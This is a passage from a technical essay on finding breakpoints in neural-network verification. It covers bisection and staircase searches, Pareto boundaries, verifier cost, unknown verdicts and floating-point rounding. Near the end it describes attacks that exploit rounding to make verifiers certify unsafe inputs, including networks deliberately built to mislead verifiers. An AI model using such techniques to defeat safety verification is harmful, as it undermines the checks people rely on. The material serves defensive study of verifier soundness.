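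This rule takes a lot of computation when the windows are narrow. In one robustness experiment on Aurora, Yang and colleagues slid a window across two inputs, one ranging from 1.5 to 2.5 and the other from 6 to 12. The window was 0.01 wide in each input, so covering the whole area without gaps takes about 60,000 windows.

In some templates with two breakpoints, bisection still works if the user splits the property into two parts that pull in opposite directions. Suppose the user wants a threshold c that separates the toy network's outputs in two regions:

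- N(x) ≥ c for every x from 0 to 2, which is true for c up to 1
- N(x) ≤ c for every x from 2.5 to 3.5, which is true for c from 0 upwards

Both hold only for c between 0 and 1. In a search from -2 to 6, the combined property fails at both ends, so the search needs a separate verdict on each part to tell which way to move. At the midpoint, c = 2, the lower limit on N fails, so c is too high and the search can drop everything above 2. At the next midpoint, c = 0, both parts hold. Two ordinary bisections, one on each side of 0, then find the breakpoints at 0 and 1. If both parts had failed at the same c, no threshold would work, because the upper limit would still fail at any lower c and the lower limit would still fail at any higher c.

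In *Learning Specifications for Labelled Patterns*, Basset, Dang and colleagues developed this kind of search for any number of parameters. They used it to tune a heartbeat detector for electrocardiograms, which raises more false alarms when loosened and misses more beats when tightened.

### Two parameters give a boundary

Most properties have more than one number worth varying. A network with two inputs shows what changes:

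*N(x₁, x₂) = 4 - 2x₁ - x₂*

The template is *N(x₁, x₂) ≥ 0 for every x₁ from 0 to a and every x₂ from 0 to b*. The output is lowest at x₁ = a and x₂ = b, so the property holds exactly when 4 - 2a - b ≥ 0. The boundary between true and false is the line 2a + b = 4.

There is no single largest safe box. A box with a = 1 and b = 2 is safe, and so is one with a = 1.5 and b = 1, but neither contains the other. Enlarging either in any direction makes it unsafe. A search over two parameters therefore has to return a boundary, or the user has to say which point on it matters.

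With several parameters, FindBreakpoints steps linearly through the values of every parameter except the last, and bisects on the last one for each combination. If a runs from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 4, both in steps of 0.1, there are 21 values of a. Each bisection on b takes at most eight calls, so the total is at most 168. The search actually takes 162 calls, because at a = 0 the property holds for every b up to 4 and the search over b ends after two calls.

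Like bisection on a single parameter, the nested search can miss breakpoints when both ends of a range have the same verdict. In the Aurora robustness experiment, a row that crosses the safe central zone is Falsified at both ends, so bisection along it finds nothing. The search is less likely to miss breakpoints along the outer parameter because the algorithm steps through that parameter's values regardless of the verdicts.

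Each row of the nested search also starts from scratch and ignores what the previous row established. If the property fails at a = 0.5 and b = 3.1, it also fails at a = 0.6 and b = 3.1, because that box is larger. A staircase walk uses this. It starts with the smallest a and the largest b and follows two rules:

- After Proven, record b as the limit for this value of a, then raise a by one step.
- After Falsified, lower b by one step.

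In the example, the walk starts at a = 0 and b = 4, where the verdict is Proven. At a = 0.1, the verdict is Falsified for b = 4 and b = 3.9 and Proven for b = 3.8, so the walk records 3.8 and moves on to a = 0.2. Each call rules out one of the 21 values of a or one of the 41 values of b, so the walk takes at most 21 + 41 - 1 = 61 calls. Here it takes exactly 61, about a third of the nested search's total. Both searches find the same boundary.

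Gafni (2021), in *A 2-Dimensional Binary Search for Integer Pareto Frontiers*, shows that little improvement is possible on a square grid. With n values per parameter, bisecting row by row takes a number of calls proportional to n log n, while the best possible method takes a number proportional to n. The proof counts the possible boundaries, and the same count for this grid gives about 1.84 × 10¹⁶ staircases. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, and 54 halvings are just too few to leave only one, so no method can guarantee to finish in fewer than 55 calls. The walk comes within six calls of this minimum.

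The walk loses its advantage when one parameter needs much finer resolution than the other. With three values of a and steps of 0.001 for b, row-by-row bisection takes at most 3 × 14 = 42 calls, whereas the walk may take 4,003.

### Learning a boundary from yes-or-no answers

Engineers who analyse recorded signals faced this problem before people who verify networks did. In *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012) take a recording of a system's behaviour and a requirement with unknown numbers in it, and look for values that make the requirement true of the recording. Their main example is a controlled signal that should recover from a disturbance. Whenever the signal reaches or exceeds a threshold, it must drop below it again within a given time and stay there for a given time. The threshold and the two times are the three parameters.

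Computing the exact set of valid parameters by algebra took about 84 seconds with the signal reduced to 16 sample points, and ran past the ten-minute limit with 32. A search that checked whether the requirement held for one combination of parameters at a time gave an approximate boundary for the full signal of 1,024 points.

Asarin and colleagues use the fact that each answer settles a whole corner of the parameter space. In the two-input example, a verdict of Proven at a = 1 and b = 2 also proves the property for every box inside that one. A verdict of Falsified at a = 1.2 and b = 2 also refutes it for every box containing that one. The boundary must lie in the region that no answer has settled, and the width of that region limits the error. Their search places each new query where it will narrow the region most.

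One way to choose the queries is to bisect along diagonals, as Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) explain in *Time-Series Learning using Monotonic Logical Properties*. The example starts with a rectangle of parameter values, with a from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 4. Bisecting along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (2, 4) finds the point (1, 2), where the diagonal crosses the boundary. Everything below and to the left of that point is safe, and everything above and to the right is unsafe, which settles half the rectangle. The boundary must run through the other two quarters, so the method repeats the step in each, finding (0.5, 3) and (1.5, 1). After these three searches, only a quarter of the original rectangle is unsettled.

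This gives a rough picture of the whole boundary earlier than the staircase walk does, and the user can stop once it is good enough. *ParetoLib*, a free Python library for such searches, stops when the total volume of the unsettled boxes falls below a chosen limit or when it has examined a set number of boxes. It returns the settled region on each side and the gap between them. The user can plug in any program that answers yes or no for a given point. In principle this includes a neural-network verifier, but someone would have to write the connection, because the programs that come with the library check recorded signals, simple formulas and Matlab models. The time per answer would also differ. Checking a requirement against one recorded signal takes time proportional to the signal's length, while a verifier has to cover every input in a region.

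All of these methods need more verifier calls as the number of parameters grows. After a diagonal search, two boxes remain to be searched with two parameters, six with three and 14 with four. Asarin and colleagues call exponential growth unavoidable. The rectangle in the Mountain Car property has four sides, and each could be a parameter. With 41 values per side, trying every combination would take about 2.8 million calls. Gafni gives a better upper limit for the general case by fixing all parameters but two, searching that two-dimensional slice, and repeating for every setting of the rest. With the staircase walk, this takes up to 81 calls for each of 1,681 slices, or 136,161 in all. Yang and colleagues say they measure the gap, the distance that guides training, in only one parameter because finding breakpoints takes so much computation.

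### Choosing one point on the boundary

To get a single number from a boundary, a user has to add a criterion for choosing a point on it. Yang and colleagues choose the point closest to the original input and call this counterfactual explanation. If the original values in the two-input example are a = 0 and b = 0, the closest point on the line 2a + b = 4 is a = 1.6 and b = 0.8, at a distance of about 1.79. This distance can serve as a margin, but it depends on the units. Measuring the second input in thousandths would change both the distance and the closest point.

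Another option is to find one box that can't grow any further. *Computing the Complete Pareto Front* (2015) does this by starting from a point known to be acceptable and bisecting along each parameter in turn. From the safe box a = 1 and b = 1, extending a first gives a = 1.5 and b = 1, while extending b first gives a = 1 and b = 2. Neither of these boxes can grow further, so the order of the parameters determines which one the search finds. The method then looks for the remaining boxes like this, using a list of the parts of the space it has not yet ruled out.

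*VeNuS* (2022), a system for image classifiers, looks for the box that scores best on a target chosen by the user, such as size. The box gives each pixel its own range, unlike the usual robustness region, the ε-ball, which limits every pixel's change to the same amount. VeNuS uses the verifier to find the directions in which the box can expand without changing the classifier's answer. One version works with any verifier by treating it as a black box. The other extends an existing verifier so that it also computes the gradient of its result, the rate at which the result changes as each side of the region moves.

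The two-input example shows why uneven growth helps. If a and b must be equal, the largest safe box has sides of 4/3 and an area of about 1.78. If they can differ, the box with the largest area has a = 1 and b = 2. Its area is 2 and its average side is 1.5, both 12.5% larger than for the equal-sided box.

The reported gains for images look much larger. *VeNuS* reports regions that contain 10⁴⁰⁷ times as many distinct images as ε-balls do, though their average diameter is only 1.28 times as large. The count grows so much more than the diameter because the number of images in a region is the product of the number of values allowed at each pixel. For an image with 3,000 pixel values, making every range 1.28 times as wide multiplies the number of images by more than 10³²⁰. The diameter better indicates how much more disturbance the classifier tolerates.

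Regions that allow different changes in different inputs may matter more for policies than for images. Pixels all share one scale, so allowing each the same change is a natural starting point. In Mountain Car, however, a change of 0.05 is less than 3% of the range of positions but more than a third of the range of velocities. If a box grew by the same amount in both, velocity would soon limit it, and its size would be a poor measure of how much error in position the policy can tolerate.

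## How much computing does the search need, and what makes it cheaper?

The cost of a breakpoint search is the number of verifier calls times the average time per call. The number of calls is easy to estimate. For a range of width R and a precision p, linear stepping takes about R/p calls and bisection about log₂(R/p). FindBreakpoints, which Yang and colleagues use, bisects on only one parameter, so with d parameters that all have the same R and p, it takes about

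*(R/p)^(d - 1) × log₂(R/p)*

calls. The table gives the totals for R/p = 100, assuming that each call takes one minute.

| Parameters | Calls | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 700 | 12 hours |
| 3 | 70,000 | 49 days |
| 4 | 7,000,000 | 13 years |

A search over one parameter needs few calls, so whether it is practical depends on how long each call takes. That time is hard to predict. It increases with the size of the network and the number of time steps the property covers, but even on the same network, a call can take less than a second at one parameter value and an hour at another.

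### Why the calls near the breakpoint take longest

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) reports how solving time depends on the margin, the amount by which a property holds or fails. The experiments started from a small network with ten inputs and four layers of 25 neurons and varied one characteristic at a time, including the margin. Properties that held or failed by a large margin were easy to decide, while those with a small margin were "significantly harder". The trend was similar for all the solvers compared, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the properties rather than from any one solver.

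A deliberately pointless network shows where the difficulty comes from:

*N(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) - ReLU(x)*

The two neurons cancel, so the output is always 1, and the breakpoint of *N(x) ≥ c for every x from 0 to 1* is c = 1. A verifier that computes a separate range for each neuron doesn't account for the cancellation. If a piece of the input range has width w, each neuron varies by w across it, so the verifier's lower bound on the output there is 1 - w. To prove the property, the verifier has to cut the input range into pieces no wider than the margin, 1 - c.

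If the search bisects on c between 0 and 3, it gets the verdict Proven at the following values.

| c | Margin | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 16 |
| 0.984375 | 0.015625 | 64 |

The last of these calls accounts for three-quarters of all the pieces. Better verifiers track how neurons depend on the input and would detect this cancellation immediately. But in larger networks their bounds are loose too, and they also have to split more as the margin shrinks.

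Counterexamples become rare close to a breakpoint on its failing side. The one-input network from the earlier sections has its lowest output, -1, at x = 3. Near that point, the property N(x) ≥ c fails on an interval of width c + 1, which is 0.5 for c = -0.5 but only 0.01 for c = -0.99.

Bisection moves towards the breakpoint, where calls are harder, so extra precision adds few calls but can add a lot of time. This also narrows bisection's advantage over linear stepping. With 1,000 steps in the range, linear stepping takes about 100 times as many calls. But most of those calls are easy because they are far from the breakpoint, so linear stepping does only about four times as much work if the work per call is proportional to one over the margin, as in the example.

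In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied networks built from simple logic gates instead of ordinary neurons. They looked for the lowest confidence level above which a network always gives the same classification to two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity. In both models for which they plotted solving times, the time rose as the confidence level approached this breakpoint. Bosman and colleagues use the same pattern to explain why many calls ran out of time or memory close to the critical epsilon of their image classifiers.

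A call near the breakpoint can still take only seconds. Every query on the two models of Kresse and colleagues took less than ten seconds. One test set used by Bunel and colleagues has 500 properties produced by a binary search, some of them extremely close to the boundary between true and false. Most solvers still decided all of them in about ten seconds, because the network was shallow.

### Running several calls at once

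Ordinary bisection can't choose its next value until the current call has finished, so one very slow call holds up the whole search. Bosman and colleagues avoid this with k-binary search, which runs k calls at the same time:

1. Divide the current range into k + 1 equal parts and start a call at each of the k dividing points.
2. When a call returns Proven, stop the calls at all laxer values, because they must be Proven too. When a call returns Falsified, stop the calls at all stricter values.
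3. Narrow the range accordingly and start new calls inside it, leaving any call that is still useful to run on.
4. If a call exceeds its time limit, stop it, record no verdict for that value, and continue with other values.
5. Finish when no untested value remains between the strictest Proven one and the laxest Falsified one.

Suppose the search runs k = 3 calls in parallel, and the breakpoint is at t = 2.5 in a range from 0 to 4. The search first tests t = 1, 2 and 3. If the call at 2 finishes first and returns Proven, the call at 1 is redundant. The search can stop that call and use the free processor to test a value between 2 and 4 while the call at 3 continues.

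If all calls took equally long, each round would cut the range to 1/(k + 1) of its width, and the search would be log₂(k + 1) times as fast as bisection. Bosman and colleagues measured the actual times on 12 networks that classify handwritten digits, with 200 possible values of epsilon and a limit of one hour per call. In the table, waiting time is how long the user waits for one image's critical epsilon, and processor time is the total across all processors.

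| k | Ideal speed-up | Measured speed-up | Waiting time (hours) | Processor time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The gain peaked at k = 8. Bosman and colleagues attribute the drop at k = 16 to memory, since the calls share a machine and each one gets less memory. The search found the same critical epsilons in all five settings.

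Bisection over 200 values should take at most eight calls, but with k = 1 the measured average was 12.7 and the maximum was 74. About 9% of all calls in the experiment ended without a verdict, and each such call makes the search try other values.

Parallel calls shorten the wait for a single breakpoint. For hundreds of breakpoints, it is better to run an ordinary bisection for a different image on each processor, which keeps all the processors busy and uses the least processor time in total. Even then, this experiment's 1,147 pairs of training image and network would take about 135 days of processor time.

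The method also needs a verifier that the search can interrupt at any time. When Bosman and colleagues moved to larger networks and to α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors, they couldn't reliably stop verifier calls, so they went back to ordinary bisection.

### Reusing work from earlier calls

Strong and colleagues describe the verifier calls in a bisection as "expensive and overlapping". After the verifier has proved a property for x from 0 to 2, a call for x from 0 to 3 rechecks the first two-thirds of the region. Checking only the new part, from 2 to 3, would give the same answer.

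VeeP, the search with adjustable steps from *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, verifies a range of changes to an image feature one slice at a time. To choose the length of the next slice, it fits curves to its recent steps. It uses these curves to predict how likely the verifier is to succeed on a slice of a given length and how much of the range would be verified per second.

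With a 90-minute limit, VeeP verified an average of at least 96% of the largest provable change and took 29 minutes. Branch and bound reached 74% in 54 minutes, and cutting the range into equal slices reached 73% in 62 minutes. In a separate experiment without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as equal slices. It took 1.2 times as long as a hypothetical tool that always uses the best slice length. All of these methods divide up a range, so the results don't measure how much time VeeP would save over a bisection such as FindBreakpoints.

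Slicing works well when the region grows in one direction. In Mountain Car, moving one side of the rectangle of positions and velocities adds another rectangle, which the verifier can check separately. When a region grows in every direction, the new part is a shell around the old one. Covering the shell exactly takes 2n boxes for n inputs, or 1,568 for an image with 784 pixels, so checking the whole region again may be quicker.

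When the parameter is an output limit, the input region stays the same and there is no new slice. The verifier could instead keep the pieces into which it has already cut the region. For the one-input network N(x) = 3 - 2·ReLU(x - 1) + 4·ReLU(x - 3), a verifier that uses separate ranges can prove N(x) ≥ -2 for x from 0 to 4 with four pieces:

| Inputs x | Lower bound on N(x) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 |
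| 2 to 3 | -1 |
| 3 to 3.5 | -2 |
| 3.5 to 4 | -1 |

If the next call raises the limit to -1.5, only the piece from 3 to 3.5 falls short. Halving it gives bounds of -1.5 and -1, which completes the proof. This takes two new bounds, whereas starting again from the whole region would have taken nine.

A search that treats the verifier as a black box gets only the verdict and loses these pieces. Solvers for logical formulas can reuse what they deduced in earlier queries, which is called incremental solving. Kresse and colleagues name it as a next step for their search.

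### Replacing the calls with one optimisation

With full reuse, the whole search uses a single tree of pieces. The program compares each piece with the lowest output found so far, rather than with a fixed limit, and drops every piece whose lower bound is not below that output. In the example, trying x = 3 gives the output -1, so the program can drop three of the four pieces and continue only with the one from 3 to 3.5. It stops when the lowest bound on the remaining pieces is close enough to the lowest output found.

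MIPVerify does this by turning the network into a mixed-integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The program describes its output y with four inequalities and a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

*y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·s,  y ≤ z - l·(1 - s)*

If s is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If s is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. A general-purpose solver can then minimise the network's output directly. It can also find the smallest change to the input that produces the unwanted output, and the size of that change is the critical epsilon.

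Strong and colleagues built the same ability into Marabou, an existing verifier. They compared their extension with MIPVerify and with a bisection search that called the ordinary version of Marabou until it had narrowed the range to 0.0001. Each method had two hours of processor time per problem.

| Problem | Number | MIPVerify | Marabou extension | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest harmful change to an image of a digit | 200 | 61 | 14 | 29 |
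| Smallest harmful change to one ACAS Xu input | 225 | 138 | 174 | 123 |
| Largest predicted distance of an aircraft from the runway's centre line | 180 | 180 | 126 | 120 |
| Largest lead of a wrong ACAS Xu output over the right one | 180 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| All | 785 | 469 | 411 | 354 |

Direct optimisation solved more problems overall, but neither optimiser was best on all four sets. On the digit images, bisection solved twice as many problems as the optimiser built by extending the same verifier. Strong and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Their bisection may have done better because it starts in the middle of the range and, if it finds a counterexample there, never has to check the largest and hardest regions, while an optimiser starts from the whole region.

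Keeping the verifier separate from the search also has practical advantages. An optimiser is tied to the verifier it extends, and verifiers have improved quickly. Bosman and colleagues chose k-binary search because it lets them use whichever verifier suits the network's layers and the property being checked. For similar reasons, Yang and colleagues built Reinfier on three existing programs, DNNV, Marabou and Verisig. A bisection that runs out of time can also still report a range. The Marabou extension returns only "time-out", although an optimiser of this kind could in principle report the bounds it has reached.

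If an optimiser is available for the network and property, it is worth trying first when searching for an output limit. The evidence is more evenly balanced when searching for the size of an input region.

### Making each call faster

A faster verifier shortens every call, regardless of the search method. BMiner, which Ren and colleagues published in July 2026, saves time by making several case splits before computing the next bound.

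Skipping ahead is only efficient if the bound rises steadily. In α,β-CROWN the bound can fall after a split, because the tool chooses its approximations afresh each time. Ren and colleagues examined trees that α,β-CROWN produced for five networks and found that between 96.6% and 99.9% of individual splits left the bound the same or higher. A fall adds some time but can't make the verdict wrong, since the tool still proves every piece.

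The version of BMiner that doubles its steps took only about 4% less time than α,β-CROWN. The version that predicts the right depth from the size of the bound took 17% to 18.1% less time on average for four of the five networks, and 29% less for the smallest. On individual problems, the result ranged from 44.7% less time to 16.7% more. The slowdowns occur when the tool jumps too far and has to go back.

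Most of the reduction in computation comes from long branches. In one problem, the predictive version needed an average of 6.3 bound computations for each branch with 16 to 40 splits. Calls near a breakpoint tend to need more splitting, so BMiner might reduce computation more in a breakpoint search than on an ordinary set of problems, but Ren and colleagues didn't test this.

On the failing side of the breakpoint, a single counterexample settles a call, so speed there depends on how quickly the verifier can find one. Ren and colleagues also tested Oliva, a verifier designed for this. Within the 1,000-second limit, it found counterexamples for 44 of the 500 problems, compared with seven for α,β-CROWN, but it proved far fewer properties. A bisection usually needs both proofs and counterexamples, so it could run a verifier of each kind in parallel and take the first answer.

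Simple attacks, which follow the network's slope towards a bad output, are faster still, but they cannot prove that a limit holds. Strong and colleagues found that three of them typically finished in less than half a second. The most accurate one often came close to the true optimum, though some results were far off. Running an attack before the search can therefore save several calls. If it finds the output -1 in the one-input network, every limit above -1 is already Falsified. One call at c = -1.01 then returns Proven, so the breakpoint lies between -1.01 and -1. That call is hard because it is so close to the breakpoint, but bisection to the same precision would also need a call about that close.

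### What size of network is within reach?

The 2026 competition winner's 94% success rate is for problems with fixed limits. A breakpoint search keeps creating new problems close to the boundary, where the success rate is likely to be lower.

The difference is visible on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons each. In 2017, the best method that Bunel and colleagues tested decided 98.4% of 188 fixed properties of these networks within an hour. Strong and colleagues later gave their optimisers two hours to find the exact largest error, and the better one succeeded in 97 of 180 cases. Finding the exact number seems much harder than checking a requirement, though the comparison is rough because the tools and computers differed.

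A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 93 of 100 problems for a digit classifier with 512 ReLU neurons, but only 53 for one with 1,024. It settled 71 for a colour-photograph classifier with 6,244 ReLU neurons. The networks also differ in structure, and the problems differ in how much disturbance they allow.

The way a network is trained also affects how much computing the search needs. When Bosman and colleagues retrained a digit classifier with two methods that make networks more robust, the number of calls that timed out rose 69-fold with one method and 59-fold with the other. For a seven-layer photograph classifier with ordinary training, they got no verdict at any epsilon for 30% of the test images, even with an hour allowed per call. With robust training, that share rose to 51% for one method and 62%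 for the other. A network that tolerates more disturbance has its breakpoints at larger regions, so the verifier has to check larger regions to find them.

Complete verifiers are practical for networks with a few hundred to several thousand ReLU neurons, though they fail on many at the upper end. Incomplete methods can handle hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to Strong and colleagues, but they leave some properties undecided. Bosman and colleagues say that current verifiers don't scale to the largest modern networks, which have billions of parameters. A policy with a handful of inputs and a few small layers is a much better candidate, provided its property covers one decision or only a few steps.

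## How accurate is the resulting number?

When a bisection stops, the breakpoint lies in a bracket between the strictest value found Proven and the laxest value found Falsified. In the search for how far the region from 0 to t can extend, the bracket was 2.5 to 2.5625. The Proven end, here 2.5, is the safe one to report because, if the verdicts are right, a margin computed from it may be too small by up to the precision but is never too large. A margin computed from the Falsified end may be too large by up to the same amount. For an upper limit such as N(x) ≤ c, the safe end is the upper one because larger values are laxer.

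Bosman and colleagues report the largest tested epsilon for which the verifier returns Proven. They tested their digit classifiers at epsilons from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. If the true critical epsilon is 0.0035, the verifier returns Proven at 0.003 and Falsified at 0.005, so they record 0.003, which is 14% too low. For a critical epsilon of 0.1, the same 0.002 step would cause an error of at most 2%.

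If the required value lies inside the bracket, even the sign of the margin is uncertain. For example, if t has to reach 2.55 and the bracket is 2.5 to 2.5625, the margin could be anywhere from -0.05 to almost +0.0125. One verifier call at the required value determines the sign, so it makes sense to start the search there.

### When the verifier returns unknown

A verdict of unknown moves neither end of the bracket, but the user can still get a valid result by searching twice, once for the last Proven value, treating unknown as "not Proven", and once for the first Falsified value, treating unknown as "not Falsified".

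Suppose the verifier runs out of time for every t between 2.3 and 2.9. The calls at 0, 4, 2 and 3 give the same results as before and narrow the range to between 2 and 3. The two searches then continue separately, to a precision of 0.1.

| Looking for | t | Verdict | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Proven value | 2.5 | unknown | 2 to 2.5 |
| | 2.25 | Proven | 2.25 to 2.5 |
| | 2.375 | unknown | 2.25 to 2.375 |
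| | 2.3125 | unknown | 2.25 to 2.3125 |
| First Falsified value | 2.75 | unknown | 2.75 to 3 |
| | 2.875 | unknown | 2.875 to 3 |
| | 2.9375 | Falsified | 2.875 to 2.9375 |

The breakpoint therefore lies between 2.25 and 2.9375. This bracket is 0.6875 wide instead of 0.0625, but the verdicts at both ends are definite.

Bosman and colleagues call the width of the bracket the verification gap. When they ran two calls at a time, 61 of their 2,301 searches (2.6%) ended with a failed call inside the bracket. They found wider brackets on more complex networks.

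Unknown verdicts lower the Proven end, so the reported margin depends on the time limit as well as the policy, which can distort comparisons. In Bosman and colleagues' experiments, robust training greatly increased the number of time-outs, so the Proven ends alone may understate how much the training helped. Reporting both ends avoids a false ranking. For example, if one policy has a bracket of 2.25 to 2.94 and another has 2.4 to 2.5, either could have the larger margin.

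### Tools that supply only one end

An incomplete verifier that returns only Proven or unknown gives a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, while an attack gives only an upper bound. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods for certifying robustness, describes the two bounds as approaching the same value from opposite sides.

For the one-input network N(x) = 3 - 2·ReLU(x - 1) + 4·ReLU(x - 3), the breakpoint of the property *N(x) ≥ c for every x from 0 to 4* is -1. A verifier that combines a separate range for each neuron, without splitting, can prove the property only up to c = -3. An attack at x = 2.8 gets the output -0.6, which refutes the property for every c above -0.6. Together, the two results place the breakpoint between -3 and -0.6.

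Bisecting on the incomplete verifier's verdicts to a precision of 0.001 would give -3.000, which is wrong by 2 because it marks where the verifier's bounds become too loose, not where the network fails. Li and colleagues cite a proof that no verifier that always runs in polynomial time can limit this error for every network by guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the true critical epsilon, even a hundredth. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

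The gap can also be large in practice. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives figures for a classifier of colour photographs at one fixed disturbance. A fast incomplete method certified 46.1% of the test images, and attacks broke at least 33.4%, leaving the remaining 20.5% undecided.

### Verdicts that change back and forth

Across a nested family of regions, the true answer changes at most once, but a verifier's verdicts can change more often. One reason is that the verifier adapts its approximations to each region.

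Many verifiers bound a ReLU neuron from below with a straight line. If z is the neuron's input, the lines 0 and z are both valid, since ReLU(z) is never below either. Suppose a verifier picks whichever line leaves the smaller area between itself and the ReLU curve. Suppose also that the network is N(x) = ReLU(x) and the property is *N(x) ≥ -0.5 for every x from a to 1*. The property is true for every a, and raising a relaxes it by leaving fewer inputs to cover.

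| a | Line chosen | Lower bound on N(x) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1.1 | 0 | 0 | Proven |
| -0.9 | z | -0.9 | unknown |
| -0.4 | z | -0.4 | Proven |

The verifier proves the strictest property in the table but fails to prove a less strict one. Real tools would settle this example by combining several bounds and splitting the region, but they too make choices that depend on the region. A call on a smaller region can also time out because of an unlucky choice of splits or a busy machine.

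Such unknowns don't make the result less accurate if the search applies each definite verdict to every value of a that it settles. For example, if the verifier returns Proven at a = -1.1, the property also holds at a = -0.9, even if the verifier returns unknown there. But a search that treats unknown as Falsified could report a breakpoint at a = -1 or a = -0.5, although the property never fails.

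Bisection can never reveal the more serious contradiction, in which the verifier returns Proven at a stricter value than one where it returns Falsified. Bisection tests only values inside its current bracket, so every value it finds Proven is laxer than every value it finds Falsified. To look for errors, the user has to test outside the bracket, for example by attacking the network in regions that the verifier has reported as safe.

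### Rounding errors

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so each addition or multiplication can be slightly wrong. In single precision, a common format for running networks, the error can be about six parts in 100 million. It can be about five parts in 10,000 in half precision and about one part in 10¹⁶ in double precision.

Murray points out that rounding occurs both when the deployed network runs and when the verifier does its own calculations. It can make the margin too small or too large, and the second error is the dangerous one. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and several other leading verifiers assume exact arithmetic in both calculations.

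Rounding matters most at a breakpoint, where the worst output is exactly at the limit and the smallest error can change the verdict. How far a rounding error moves the breakpoint depends on how steeply the worst output changes with the parameter. The toy network's output falls by 2 per unit of x at x = 2.5, so an output error of 10⁻⁶ moves the breakpoint by only 5 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose instead that a network's output falls to 10⁻⁷ at x = 1, stays there until x = 5 and then drops below 0. Its breakpoint is about 5 in exact arithmetic, but with an error of 10⁻⁶ the deployed network could already fail at x = 1.

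Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used searches of this kind to break a verifier's guarantees. They tested MIPVerify, which is complete, on a classifier of handwritten digits and one of colour photographs. For each classifier they took 32 images that the verifier had declared robust and treated each one as follows:

1. Darken the image by a factor, and bisect on that factor until two values less than 10⁻⁷ apart get different verdicts. Keep the version that is still Proven.
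2. Bisect on the required lead of the correct class over the others, again to within 10⁻⁷. The verifier then returns an image inside the allowed region that is almost misclassified.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keep the changes that reduce the lead. After 1,000 rounds, check whether the network misclassifies the result.

The final image still lies inside the region that the verifier had certified as safe. Jia and Rinard repeated the attack on five implementations of the same network, which do the same calculations in different ways. The table shows how many of the 32 images the attack succeeded on.

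| Implementation | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, was the easiest to break. The success rate doesn't apply to ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard first moved every image to the verifier's boundary. The result still matters for a breakpoint search, which also ends at that boundary.

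Looser bounds give some protection against false claims. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claim about them. Murray tested whether this looseness is always enough, using a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations exactly. Murray bisected between an image and a misclassified version of it, and found false certificates for all three classifiers tested. The disturbances involved depend on the number format.

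| Format | Disturbances with false certificates |
|---|---|
| Half precision | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single precision | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double precision | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Murray's attack found no false certificates at disturbances of 0.141 to 0.3, the sizes normally used to test these classifiers. For an ordinary policy that runs in single precision, a search precision of 0.001 therefore probably adds much more error than rounding does. In half precision, the two errors could be similar in size.

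A network from an untrusted source can be built so that the certifier issues false certificates. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision, rounding the large numbers loses the small digits that decide the answer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a disturbance of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the photograph classifier, the same change made at least 370 certificates false, or 7.9%.

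Szász and colleagues built networks to mislead verifiers, and a simple sum shows how these networks can detect the arithmetic they run in. In exact arithmetic, 10⁸ + 1 - 10⁸ equals 1. In single precision, working from left to right gives 0, because neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart and the 1 is lost to rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. The output of a neuron that computes this sum therefore depends on both the precision and the order of the additions, and the rest of the network can behave safely for one result and unsafely for the other. A verifier that bounds the exact output perfectly can then be wrong about the deployed network by any amount.

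Rounding also affects Falsified verdicts. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample can produce different outputs on different hardware, so it may break the property on one machine and not on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. If a counterexample doesn't break the property on the deployment hardware, the reported margin is too small.

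### Allowing for rounding

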